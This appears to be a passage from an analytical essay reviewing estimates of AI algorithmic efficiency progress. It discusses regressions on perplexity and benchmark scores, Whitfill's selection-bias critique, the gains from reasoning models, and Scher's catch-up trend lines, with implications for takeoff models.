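Ho and colleagues also tried a simpler check that didn't use a scaling law. They took the models that roughly matched an older model's perplexity and fitted a line to the compute each had needed. In the final version of the paper, this gave halving times of 11.7 months for matching Megatron-LM, a large 2019 transformer, and 16.6 months for matching ALiBi, a later one, or gains of only 2.0× and 1.7× a year. In the first version, the same method had given 14.9 months for Megatron-LM but 5.9 for GPT-2. They put little weight on the method because each line is fitted to only a handful of models, but it is the most direct reading of their final dataset, and it gives slower progress than their headline estimate.

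To test whether progress had sped up, they let the rate differ before and after a chosen year. The later rate was much faster when the break was at the start of 2017, but usually only slightly faster when it was in other years from 2016 to 2020. They don't see strong evidence of acceleration, though the dataset is too small to rule out a modest one. These results are of little help to a modeller who needs the current rate rather than an 11-year average.

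### Compute, algorithms, parameters and data

At a halving time of 7.5 months, algorithmic progress from 2014 to 2023 was equivalent to about a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, according to the trend Ho and colleagues use. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute, and physical compute accounts for about 58% of that increase on a log scale.

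They are cautious about the 22,000 figure. No saving in their dataset is even half that large, and the figure relies on the parallel-curve assumption.

Ho and colleagues also use a second method, which attributes a smaller share of the improvement to algorithms. It relies on Shapley values, a technique from game theory for dividing a joint result among its causes. They start with an old model, introduce the changes one at a time (more parameters, more data, better algorithms), and record how much each lowers the predicted perplexity. Because the result depends on the order, they average over all orders. They attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement to more compute and data, and 5% to 40% to algorithms.

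The algorithmic share is smaller in later comparisons. It was about 44% between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 one, but only 13% between a 2018 transformer and Gopher, DeepMind's 2021 model. Developers began spending far more on compute around 2018, which would reduce the algorithmic share even if algorithmic efficiency kept improving at the same rate.

The transformer accounts for a large part of the algorithmic gain. Ho and colleagues added a term that lowers the loss for transformers only, and found that the architecture was equivalent to 9.6 times more compute, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5. On a log scale, that is about 23% of the total gain, or nearly two years of average progress. Because so much of the gain came from one invention, a smooth exponential trend describes this history only crudely.

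The regression is much worse at separating better use of parameters from better use of data. In the final fit, data productivity accounts for essentially all the progress, and parameter productivity is flat or slightly negative. But when a resample of the dataset gives a higher rate for parameters, it gives a lower one for data, and the total stays fairly steady. In the essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls the split weak evidence because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes made parameters the main source of the gains.

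A gain in data productivity may do little to increase the number of AI workers that the same chips can run, which matters for takeoff models. The regression also can't separate the effect of better text from the effect of better methods for learning from the same text, so the "algorithmic" figure includes both.

### Why the calendar is hard to separate from compute

The most serious problem is that newer models also tend to be bigger. Ho and colleagues list this among their limitations, and a simplified version of their equation shows what it does. Suppose parameters are plentiful and there is no floor, so that only the data term matters. Then

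$$\ln L = \text{constant} - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}\, t$$

Now suppose that every developer in a given year used the same amount of data, and that this amount grew by $s$ log points a year. The loss would fall by a total of $k = \beta s + \beta_{\text{year}}$ log points a year. The regression could measure $k$ very accurately and still reveal nothing about how much of it came from data and how much from better algorithms. The efficiency rate would be

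$$g = \frac{\beta_{\text{year}}}{\beta} = \frac{k}{\beta} - s$$

and any value of $\beta$ would fit equally well. A low $\beta$ would imply fast algorithmic progress and a high one would imply slow progress, or even regress.

This effect is extreme in one of the rejected variants, which used total compute in place of separate terms for parameters and data. The fitted exponent was only 0.004, and the halving time fell to between one and five months. Ho and colleagues had good reasons to discard this variant, because it predicted held-out models far worse than the others and treats a one-parameter model trained on $10^{24}$ tokens as equal to a sensible model with the same compute. But the same mechanism affects their preferred equation.

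The real data aren't as bad as the hypothetical case, because models published in the same year differ widely in size. The regression can estimate $\beta$ only because of these differences. It compares the larger and smaller models of, say, 2019 and attributes the difference in loss to size. This works only if the larger models were otherwise like the smaller ones.

### Whitfill's objection

The equation assumes that every developer in a given year has equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this would rule out one company having better methods than another, or than a university. Developers also choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. Compute is therefore probably what economists call endogenous, meaning that it depends partly on differences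 in algorithm quality that the regression leaves out.

Whitfill adds the missing quantity as $\varepsilon$, the amount by which a developer's data productivity exceeds the average for its year, in log points:

$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}\, t - \beta \varepsilon$$

Nobody has data on $\varepsilon$, so Ho and colleagues had to leave it out of the regression. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, $D$ and $\varepsilon$ rise together, and the regression estimate for $D$ includes the effect of both. The regression then overestimates $\beta$ and underestimates the efficiency rate. If developers with better algorithms use less data, it underestimates $\beta$ and overestimates the efficiency rate.

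The size of the error follows from the standard formula for an omitted variable. Let $g$ be the true rate of progress and $\hat g$ the measured one. Let $V$ be the variance in $\ln D$ that remains after removing its trend over time, and $c$ the covariance between $\ln D$ and $\varepsilon$. With $s$ still the yearly growth of $\ln D$, Whitfill's result is

$$\hat g - g = -(g + s)\,\frac{c}{V + c}$$

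The bias has the opposite sign to $c$ as long as $V + c$ is positive. The two problems also make each other worse. If dataset sizes closely track the date, $V$ is small, and even a slight tendency for better developers to use more or less data causes a large error.

The sign of $c$ is unknown. Companies that are good at building large datasets may also be good at designing algorithms, which would make $c$ positive and the 3× figure too low. But Whitfill also describes a race between two companies in which the one with better algorithms can release the leading model with a modest amount of data, so it has no reason to use more. That would make $c$ negative and the 3× figure too high. The evidence from more recent models is only suggestive. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found up to 61-fold differences in efficiency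 between developers, and a weak, statistically insignificant tendency for developers of larger models to be less efficient.

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran a simulation with the actual dataset sizes and publication dates from the 2024 study. He generated the losses himself, using a data exponent of 0.37 and a true rate of progress of 0.45 log points a year, which he writes as 45% (a yearly factor of 1.57×). He then gave each model a random $\varepsilon$ with a chosen correlation with dataset size, ran the regression, and repeated this 1,000 times for each correlation. The regression gave 16.5% a year (1.18×) when the correlation was 0.5, and 93% (2.5×) when it was −0.5.

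Whitfill warns against taking these magnitudes too seriously, because they depend on how much developers' algorithms differ within a year, which he had to choose himself. Still, the formula can be used in reverse to calculate which true rates could produce a measured one. The simulation results imply that dataset sizes in the 2024 study grew by about 0.95 log points a year. With the same amounts of selection as in the simulation, a measured data rate of 0.90, as in the study's first version, could come from a true rate of 0.43 or 1.37. In yearly factors, the measured 2.5× could be a true 1.5× or 3.9×.

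### Is the estimate nine times too high?

Whitfill's most quoted number comes from comparing two estimates of the data exponent. The exponent is 0.04 in the first version of the 2024 study. He gives it as about 0.37 in experiments where researchers train many models with the same algorithms, so that selection can't affect the result. The efficiency rate is $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, so an exponent that is nine times too low would make the rate nine times too high. The true rate in log points would be about 0.12 instead of 1.04, which means a halving time of six years instead of eight months and a software improvement of only 1.12× a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Anson Ho, reviewing the evidence for Epoch AI, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

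The ninefold figure is not very reliable, for several reasons. The least important is that it depends on which published estimates are used. The 0.37 comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), in which Besiroglu, Erdil and two others re-analyzed Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated 0.285, which would make the ratio seven. Keeping 0.37 but using the exponent from the final version of the 2024 study, 0.030, would make it 12.

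A bigger problem is that dividing by nine corrects $\beta$ but not $\beta_{\text{year}}$. Whitfill's appendix shows that selection biases both, in opposite directions, leaving the total yearly improvement $k$ unchanged. If both are corrected, with $k$ fixed and data growing by 0.95 log points a year, an exponent of 0.37 implies that data alone would have lowered the loss far more than it fell. Algorithms would then have had to get worse by about 0.75 log points a year, which is impossible. Selection therefore can't explain the whole gap between 0.04 and 0.37, at least in this simplified equation.

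But the same calculation shows how sensitive the 3× figure is to the exponent. If the true exponent were twice the estimate, about 0.08 instead of 0.04, the implied rate of algorithmic progress would be zero.

Ho and colleagues noticed the discrepancy before Whitfill wrote about it, and thought that the small models in their dataset might explain the low exponent. About 80% of the models with known compute used between $4 \times 10^{17}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP. In that range, the curves of Hoffmann and colleagues, of Kaplan and colleagues and of the 2024 study have similar slopes, although their exponents are very different. The curves diverge only for smaller and larger models, so one can't tell from the dataset which exponent is right.

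This defence is stronger than it may seem, because the yearly efficiency gain is roughly the yearly fall in loss divided by the slope of the curve. If all three curves are about equally steep where most of the models lie, they should give similar efficiency rates there, whatever their exponents. But the defence covers only that range. The largest training runs now use at least 10,000 times more compute than the top of the range, so a takeoff model that applies the 3× figure to them extrapolates into a region where the curves diverge.

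Whether the equation includes a floor under the loss probably matters too. Hoffmann and colleagues' equation does, and the main equation in the 2024 study doesn't. If the loss is 3.0 and the floor is 1.8, removing 10% of the reducible part lowers the total by only 4%, so an equation with no floor needs a much smaller exponent to fit the same data. Ho and colleagues considered this explanation and gave it little weight, because adding a floor to their equation hardly changed the exponents. But the floor they estimated for WikiText-103 was zero, so they had refitted almost the same equation. They say elsewhere that their data are too poor to estimate the floor well.

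Kaplan and colleagues' equation, like the 2024 regression, has no floor, which makes it a fairer comparison. Their experiments gave an exponent of about 0.048 for total compute, close to the roughly 0.05 that the regression implies. These experiments were as free of selection bias as Hoffmann and colleagues', so the regression's low exponent is only weak evidence that it is badly biased.

Whitfill's general point still holds. Nobody knows how strongly developers' choices of compute depend on the quality of their algorithms, and even a moderate dependence would move the estimate far up or down. Ho still thinks software efficiency improves severalfold each year, partly because other approaches also give fast rates. But Whitfill argues that the objection applies to almost every estimate based on observational data, so agreement among such estimates wouldn't answer it.

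### What would identify the rate

Whitfill suggests two solutions. The more direct one is to assign compute or algorithms at random instead of letting developers choose. For example, a researcher could train a 2017 method and a 2023 method at the same five levels of compute. Algorithm quality would then be uncorrelated with training compute, so $c$ would be zero. The researcher could also make $V$ as large as the budget allows by spreading out the compute levels. The distance between the two methods' curves would show the efficiency gain without assuming a smooth yearly trend. However, such experiments are usually much smaller than the training runs that takeoff models are about, and they can include only methods the researcher knows how to reproduce.

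The other option is an instrument, something that changes how much compute developers use but is unrelated to how good their algorithms are. The regression would then use only the part of the variation in compute that the instrument predicts. For instance, if a shipping problem delayed one company's chips by six months, its next model might be smaller than planned for reasons unrelated to its research. Comparing that company with similar ones that got their chips on time would give an estimate of the effect of compute alone.

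Good instruments are hard to find, and Whitfill doesn't propose a specific one. Export controls on chips reduce some developers' compute for political reasons, but they may also affect algorithms, because a developer that is short of chips has a strong incentive to find more efficient ones. Even the shipping delay would work only if it were too short for the company to respond by changing its methods. A regression also needs many such chance events, spread over several years and affecting models whose size and training data are public, so an instrument would be most useful for the period when developers still published those details.

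## Estimates from the benchmark scores of recent models

Perplexity misses most of what post-training adds, since training a model to reason through a problem may not make it better at predicting Wikipedia articles. More recent studies therefore use benchmark scores, which measure how often a model answers exam questions correctly, solves mathematics problems or fixes software. Most of these studies find that efficiency improves faster than 3× a year.

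### Many benchmarks on one scale

It's hard to measure a long trend with one benchmark. When a benchmark is new, most models may score close to zero, and within a year or two the best ones may get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimated the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using the equation

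$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If $\alpha_b$ is 1, a model one unit more capable should score 73%. Two models can be compared without a shared benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

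The units are arbitrary, so the researchers gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The most capable models have improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The researchers didn't use release dates or training compute in the fit, so this trend is not an assumption of the method.

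### From capability to efficiency

To get an efficiency rate, Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute $F$:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

The slope $k$ is how much capability extra compute buys, and $b$ stands for the quality of the software. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate $k$ from families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size. Three generations of Meta's Llama models give an average of 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units.
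2. Subtract $k \ln F$ from each model's capability to get $b$. Among the most capable models, leaving out distilled ones, $b$ rose by 0.297 units a year.
3. Divide 0.297 by 0.168. The result is 1.77 log points, or about 6× a year.

Using models with the same recipe avoids part of Whitfill's problem, because differences in algorithms can't distort the slope. But three families of four models each are not much to estimate a slope from, and the result depends heavily on it. If capability rises by $c$ units a year and compute grows by $s$ log points, the efficiency rate is

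$$g = \frac{c}{k} - s$$

This has the same form as the perplexity regression, and a small slope again implies fast progress. With $c$ at 0.55 and compute growing 4.5× a year, a $k$ of 0.20 gives an efficiency gain of 3.5× a year, while a $k$ of 0.12 gives 22×. The published estimates are also higher when $k$ is smaller.

| Models used to estimate $k$ | $k$ | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
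|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× (2×–10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1×–10×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7×–50×) |
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 2.7× (1.1×–6.5×) |

The range across the three families is therefore 1× to 50×. The researchers are suspicious of the low slope for Llama 3.1 but found no strong reason to exclude it. The slope in the last row is probably too high, because it includes some gains that came from the newer models' better software rather than from compute.

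They also tried an ordinary least-squares regression, which estimates the effects of compute and release date together. It gives 20× a year, with a 95% interval from 7× to 40×. The published coefficients imply a $k$ of about 0.12, little more than half the value in the last row of the table. Including the date in the regression therefore raises the estimate from about 3× to 20× a year, a sign that these data separate the effects of compute and time poorly.

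The researchers also used a more direct method that needs no equation for compute. They took a band of capability 0.3 units wide, found the first model in it, and looked for later models in the same band that used less compute than any before them. They fitted a line to the decline in compute over time. The median gain across ten bands was about 10× a year, but individual bands ranged from 2× to 400×, and the estimates aren't independent because neighbouring bands overlap. Short gaps between releases can also produce implausibly high annual rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute, which would be a 244-million-fold gain if that rate continued for a year.

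The rise in capability at fixed compute is much less sensitive to $k$. It was between 0.26 and 0.40 units a year across the Llama families, while the corresponding efficiency rates ranged from 4× to 20×. At 0.3 units a year, better software alone would take three and a half years to close the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A takeoff model that converts efficiency back into capability with the same $k$ would lose little accuracy because the errors mostly cancel, but the full error remains in a model that uses the efficiency rate to estimate the number of AI workers.

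### Differences between developers

Mertens and colleagues allowed efficiency to differ between developers. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Their regression predicts the log-odds of a correct answer from training compute, the release period and the developer. They attribute the remaining variation to the individual models. They excluded reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering.

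Ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.789, and moving from the earliest of three release periods to the latest raised them by 0.692. The ratio of the second number to the first is 0.88 orders of magnitude, so matching a given score took 7.5 times less compute in the latest period than in the earliest. The midpoints of those two periods are about 20 months apart, so the rate was roughly 3.5× a year. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the total gain was 11×.

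All of the measured gain came between the first two periods, because the middle period's effect was 0.702, slightly above the latest period's. The size of the gain depends on which models are in the sample. Applying the same formula to the published coefficients for the ten major developers gives a total gain of only 2.2× across their 122 models, with 1.7× for the smaller half of those models and 51× for the larger half. The 7.5× figure therefore averages over groups that seem to have improved at very different rates.

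The differences between developers were even larger. The regression estimated that Microsoft used compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. Within a single developer, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. That 41-fold spread equals about three years of progress at 3.5× a year, so comparing two individual models can give almost any rate of progress.

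Some of these differences may come from how the study counts compute. It multiplies all of a model's parameters by its training tokens, but many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. The study puts DeepSeek-V3 at $10^{25.8}$ FLOP. The data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* include only the 37 billion parameters active for each token, which gives $3.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about 18 times less. The study's higher estimate would make DeepSeek's models look much less efficient than they are.

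The same problem affects the study's conclusion that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues compare the 7.5× efficiency gain with growth of nearly 5,000× in the compute of the top-scoring models, from Llama 2 70B in 2023 to GPT-4.5 in 2025. At the usual fivefold growth a year, compute would have risen only about 13-fold between those releases. The starting point is too low, because GPT-4 came out before Llama 2 and used about 26 times as much compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. The figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate that the researchers call very uncertain. They repeated the analysis without such estimates and still found that scale dominated, but the top model was then DeepSeek-V3. With Epoch AI's figure for that model, compute would have grown about fourfold since Llama 2, instead of 80-fold.

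Even if the measured gaps between developers are several times too large, they are a problem for takeoff models that use one software level for the whole field. A constant gap would do little harm, because these models set today's level to 1 and require only its growth rate. A changing gap matters more, because the leader's growth rate then differs from the field's. If the field improves 3× a year while the leading company's advantage widens from 2× to 8× over three years, the leader's software improves 4.8× a year. A software intelligence explosion would probably begin inside one company, so a model of it requires that company's rate of progress and research effort. Published estimates mix company-level and field-level progress, because they track a frontier that passes from one developer to another.

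Comparing models from the same developer removes some of this variation. In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho compares GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model it released in 2025. The two used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU, the older and easier test on which MMLU-Pro is based. Ho used OpenAI's other non-reasoning models to estimate how much compute the higher score would have required without efficiency gains, and got a gain of 2× to 5× a year. Over five years, that compounds to between 32× and about 3,000×.

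This estimate may be too low, because OpenAI also improved its methods between the models on the comparison curve, which makes extra compute look more useful than it was. But gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, so some of its advantage comes from extra computation each time it answers.

### What reasoning models added

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the value of reasoning training in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's earlier models, then used it to estimate how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the estimate was about 9×. This assumes that OpenAI developed o1 from GPT-4o, probably with less than 20% more training compute.

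A similar comparison used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gain was between 1× and 100×, depending on the benchmark and how long the newer model could reason, with a central estimate of about 10×.

Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of this gain to reasoning training and half to longer thinking. They could separate the two effects because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended reasoning. Because the effects multiply, a 10× total would mean about 3.2× from each. Extended reasoning also makes the model produce 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so the same chips could run fewer copies of it, though each would be more capable.

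The gain also depends on the task. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning helped a great deal in competition mathematics but hardly at all in creative writing or in guessing where someone took a photograph. One likely reason is that developers can check mathematical answers automatically, which makes it easier to train models on mathematics.

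A tenfold gain from one invention isn't a yearly rate, and measuring a trend in post-training would require knowing how much compute developers spent on it at several dates. They publish very little about this. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a 2025 reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, Epoch AI had to assume that the additional post-training took between 1% and 100% as much compute as training the original model. This range leaves the post-training compute uncertain by a factor of 100, though total training compute is uncertain by only a factor of two.

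### Whether progress has sped up

If reasoning models raised the rate of software progress, the long-run average rate is too low a starting point for a takeoff model. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up among 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as the Rosetta Stone study. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The later rate was 1.85 times the earlier one, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1.

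Ho, Denain and colleagues also found that growth sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 capability units a year. This adds little independent support, since the two analyses share much of their data. Their test also reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average when they ran it on simulated data that had none.

Both results measure changes in capability, and the implied change in efficiency is much larger. If $k$ stayed at 0.168 and compute kept growing 4.5× a year, the change from 0.35 to 0.69 units implies that efficiency growth rose from about 1.8× to 13× a year. Compute supplied most of the slower trend, so this calculation attributes nearly all of the increase to software, although some of it actually comes from models thinking longer, which doesn't count as training compute.

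This could have been a one-off jump rather than a lasting change. By the end of 2025, the index was about 12 points above the old trend. A tenfold gain in training compute is worth roughly 9 points, so the invention of reasoning models could account for most of the difference if it was equivalent to such a gain. But capability has kept rising at the faster rate. The top score was 154 in November 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* scores OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026. That is a rise of 14 to 15 points a year, which makes a one-off jump a less convincing explanation, unless compute also started growing faster.

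The results for open models are different. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed at each level of pre-training compute, and checked whether later models exceeded it more often. That score hardly changed between mid-2024 and March 2025 on four of six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and a version of GPQA, but it kept rising on MATH Level 5.

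This fits the lack of progress after the middle period in the study by Mertens and colleagues. However, both studies rely mainly on the same public leaderboard, which closed in March 2025, before most of today's reasoning models existed. They are evidence that the speed-up came from reasoning and mathematics, but only weak evidence about what has happened since the leaderboard closed.

### Tuning models to the benchmarks

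Cotra's worry that benchmarks overstate progress is more serious if developers train models on questions like those in well-known tests. Such tuning would inflate any efficiency rate estimated from benchmark scores, and newer models are probably the most affected. Aaron Scher, who estimated a rate of 16× to 60× a year for MIRI, accepts this as a limitation of his estimate.

Ho, Denain and colleagues tested whether models were tuned to benchmarks by comparing nine recent benchmarks on which leading developers had reported results with ten on which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, a difference equivalent to doubling training compute, though it could be due to chance. If tuning had added this whole difference over two years, correcting for it would lower the main estimate from 6× to about 4× a year. If the difference had stayed constant, the estimate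 would not change.

The test can't detect every kind of tuning. A developer that trains heavily on mathematics will improve on mathematics benchmarks whether or not it reports them. Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence that prior exposure to the questions had inflated leading models' scores on a 2025 mathematics competition, but that doesn't rule out heavy training on similar problems. Such training produces a real ability, but a narrower one than the efficiency rate suggests. Neither test measures how much of the gain carries over to AI research, which is the important question for a takeoff model.

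In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho says that tuning should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models do generalise to some extent. His best guess is that software efficiency improves about 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He bases this on the rough agreement between methods and on individual comparisons, such as the one between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. The estimate is a personal judgement, and he acknowledges that it could easily change.

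The upper half of Ho's range depends on evidence that is especially sensitive to the compute slope or to a few models. The lower half is easier to support, but 3× is no longer an obvious default for a takeoff model that includes post-training. Ho thinks progress may have sped up recently, and is unsure how fast it was before post-training became so important. His 10× figure should therefore be paired with recent growth in research effort, not with growth rates from the 2010s.

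## Catching up with older models versus advancing the frontier

The fastest published estimates all measure catch-up progress. Frontier progress is harder to measure because there is no older model of equal capability to compare a record-breaking model with.

### The experiment nobody ran

Suppose a 2025 model sets a record with $10^{26}$ FLOP. To work out how much its developer gained from five years of better software, we would need to know how much compute 2020 methods would have needed to set the same record, but nobody has trained a model that good with 2020 methods. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho similarly points out that data on released models can't show how good GPT-4 would have been with ten times the compute and the techniques of its time.

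Frontier progress is almost by definition unobservable, because measuring it would require training a model with the old method until it reached the new capability. If somebody had done that, the old method would have reached the capability first, and any later model that needed less compute would count as catch-up. Researchers usually train small models with the old method and extrapolate instead.

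Catch-up and frontier gains are equal if the old and new curves are parallel. Here is a made-up case where they aren't:

1. An old method scores 130 on some index with $10^{25}$ FLOP, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 9 points.
2. A new method scores 130 with $10^{24}$ FLOP, so the catch-up gain is tenfold.
3. The new method adds 12 points per tenfold increase, so it scores 142 with $10^{25}$ FLOP.
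4. The old method would need about 21 times as much compute to score 142, so the frontier gain is 21-fold.

If the old method's returns also fell to 6 points beyond $10^{25}$ FLOP, the frontier gain would be 100-fold. If its scores levelled off below 142, the gain would be infinite. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes this problem in image recognition. When the accuracy target is easy, old models soon reach it with extra compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. Algorithms seem to explain nearly everything when the target is hard, because old models might never reach it.

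Measuring how much capability rises at a fixed amount of compute avoids the counterfactual and is closer to what happens in a software intelligence explosion. The Rosetta Stone study (Ho et al.) compared models whose training compute was within a factor of about 1.4 of a reference level. On its scale, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart, capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. The two highest reference levels, around $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, both gave 1.2 units a year, but each estimate used only three models, which is far too few to tell whether software progress is faster at the frontier.

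### Lines through the cheapest models

Aaron Scher's December 2025 analysis for MIRI covers only catch-up. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index then averaged ten benchmarks. For each score threshold (5, 10, 15 and so on), he listed the models that had reached it in order of release. He kept the first model and each later one that used less compute than all those before it, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time.

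| Score of at least | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023–Aug 2025 | 15.7× | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023–Apr 2024 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023–Jul 2025 | 10.9× | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023–Jul 2025 | 8.6× | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024–Jul 2025 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024–Sep 2025 | 16.6× | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | Jan–Sep 2025 | 25.9× | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | Jan–Sep 2025 | 16.5× | 8 |
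| 45 | 6 | Feb–Sep 2025 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | Aug–Sep 2025 | 2.1× | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | Aug–Sep 2025 | 11.3× | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | Aug–Sep 2025 | 5.7× | 0 |

Twenty-two models had reached a score of 40, and six of them are on the line for that score, the first from 20 January 2025 and the last from 10 September. The line falls about sixfold over those 233 days, which extrapolates to an annual fall of 16.5×, or 1.22 orders of magnitude.

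The median of the twelve rates is 16× a year. Scher also averaged the slopes on a log scale, using the weights in the table, which he chose by judgement. This gives 1.76 orders of magnitude, or 57× a year, which he rounds to 60×. Much of the gap between the two results comes from one row, the line for 45. Without it, the weighted mean would be about 25×, while the median would hardly change.

After taking the other literature into account, Scher's own best guess is that catch-up is about 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. He previously believed it was 3×, and says he should have known that was too low because it covers only pre-training.

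As a check, he compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about $8.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher on the index with about $7.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which is 11 times less compute, or 47 times less if the pace held for a year.

### How a month becomes a factor of 244 million

Two models with similar scores, released $m$ months apart, imply a yearly gain of

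$$\left(\frac{F_1}{F_2}\right)^{12/m}$$

where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the compute used for the earlier and the later one. For xAI's Grok 4 and GPT-5, with a fivefold difference in compute and $m = 1$, the formula gives $5^{12}$, which is where the 244-million-fold gain in the Rosetta Stone study comes from. Software didn't improve at anything like that rate in the summer of 2025. A likelier explanation is that xAI used compute less efficiently than OpenAI did.

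Scher excludes Grok 4 from his main results because its compute estimate is less certain. When he included such estimates, the line for a score of 50 covered three models released within nine weeks of each other, and its slope implied a yearly gain of $2.65 \times 10^{16}$.

The exponent magnifies errors too. If one compute estimate is off by a factor of two, the yearly gain is off by a factor of two when the models are a year apart, but by a factor of about 4,000 when they are a month apart. The low rates in the table are no more reliable than the high ones. In the row for 50, the second model came out 36 days after the first and used about 7% less compute, which is well within the error of most compute estimates.

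A subtler problem is that these lines can only slope downwards, since a model joins one only by using less compute than all its predecessors. The method therefore can't give a rate below 1×, even if software is getting worse. Suppose methods never improved, but models at the 90th percentile of efficiency needed five times less compute than those at the 10th. (Mertens and colleagues found a much larger spread within single developers, 41-fold, though it is probably inflated.) If efficiency followed a bell curve on a log scale, the best of 22 models would still need only about 30% as much compute as a typical one. Chance variation of this kind could account for a good part of the sixfold fall on the line for 40.

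Picking the model that used the least compute also selects for the largest underestimates of compute. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates as high as 200× because the database had the wrong compute for a couple of models.

### Inefficient leaders and missing models

The most detailed objections came from Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone study, in a public exchange with Scher. Shah thought two models were driving the results, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people believe Meta and xAI made up for inefficient algorithms with a lot of compute. Whoever matches such a model next will look extremely efficient. Shah suggested reporting two rates, one for catching up with Grok or Llama and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

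Scher had already noticed the problem in his own data. Grok 3 is the first model on the line for 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute. But when he recalculated every line with one model left out at a time, the line for 45 still fell by 3.5 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3,300×, without Grok 3. The lines for 30, 35 and 40, which contain neither of the suspect models, give 16× to 26×. When he reran the whole analysis without either model, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×.

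Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, but noted that the change was still large for what was probably the effect of one data point. He reasonably preferred the median. The rerun shows that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 aren't responsible for the high rates, but the 30,000× figure is still absurd without Grok 3.

Scher also had to leave out many closed models, because outsiders don't know how much compute they used. These omissions can bias a trend line either way. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level, and it plausibly used less compute, so including it would make that line less steep. Including an efficient later model at the end of a line would make the line steeper. Shah expects that the omissions usually make catch-up look too slow.

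Weak early models are missing as well. GPT-4 scores 21.5 but is the first model on the lines for 5, 10, 15 and 20, so all four lines start from the same point. GPT-3.5 Turbo came out earlier and scored 8.3, but it has no compute estimate. Some of the older scores are estimates by Artificial Analysis rather than test results. Starting in July 2024 avoids most of these and gives much the same result, with a median of 17× and a weighted mean of 71×.

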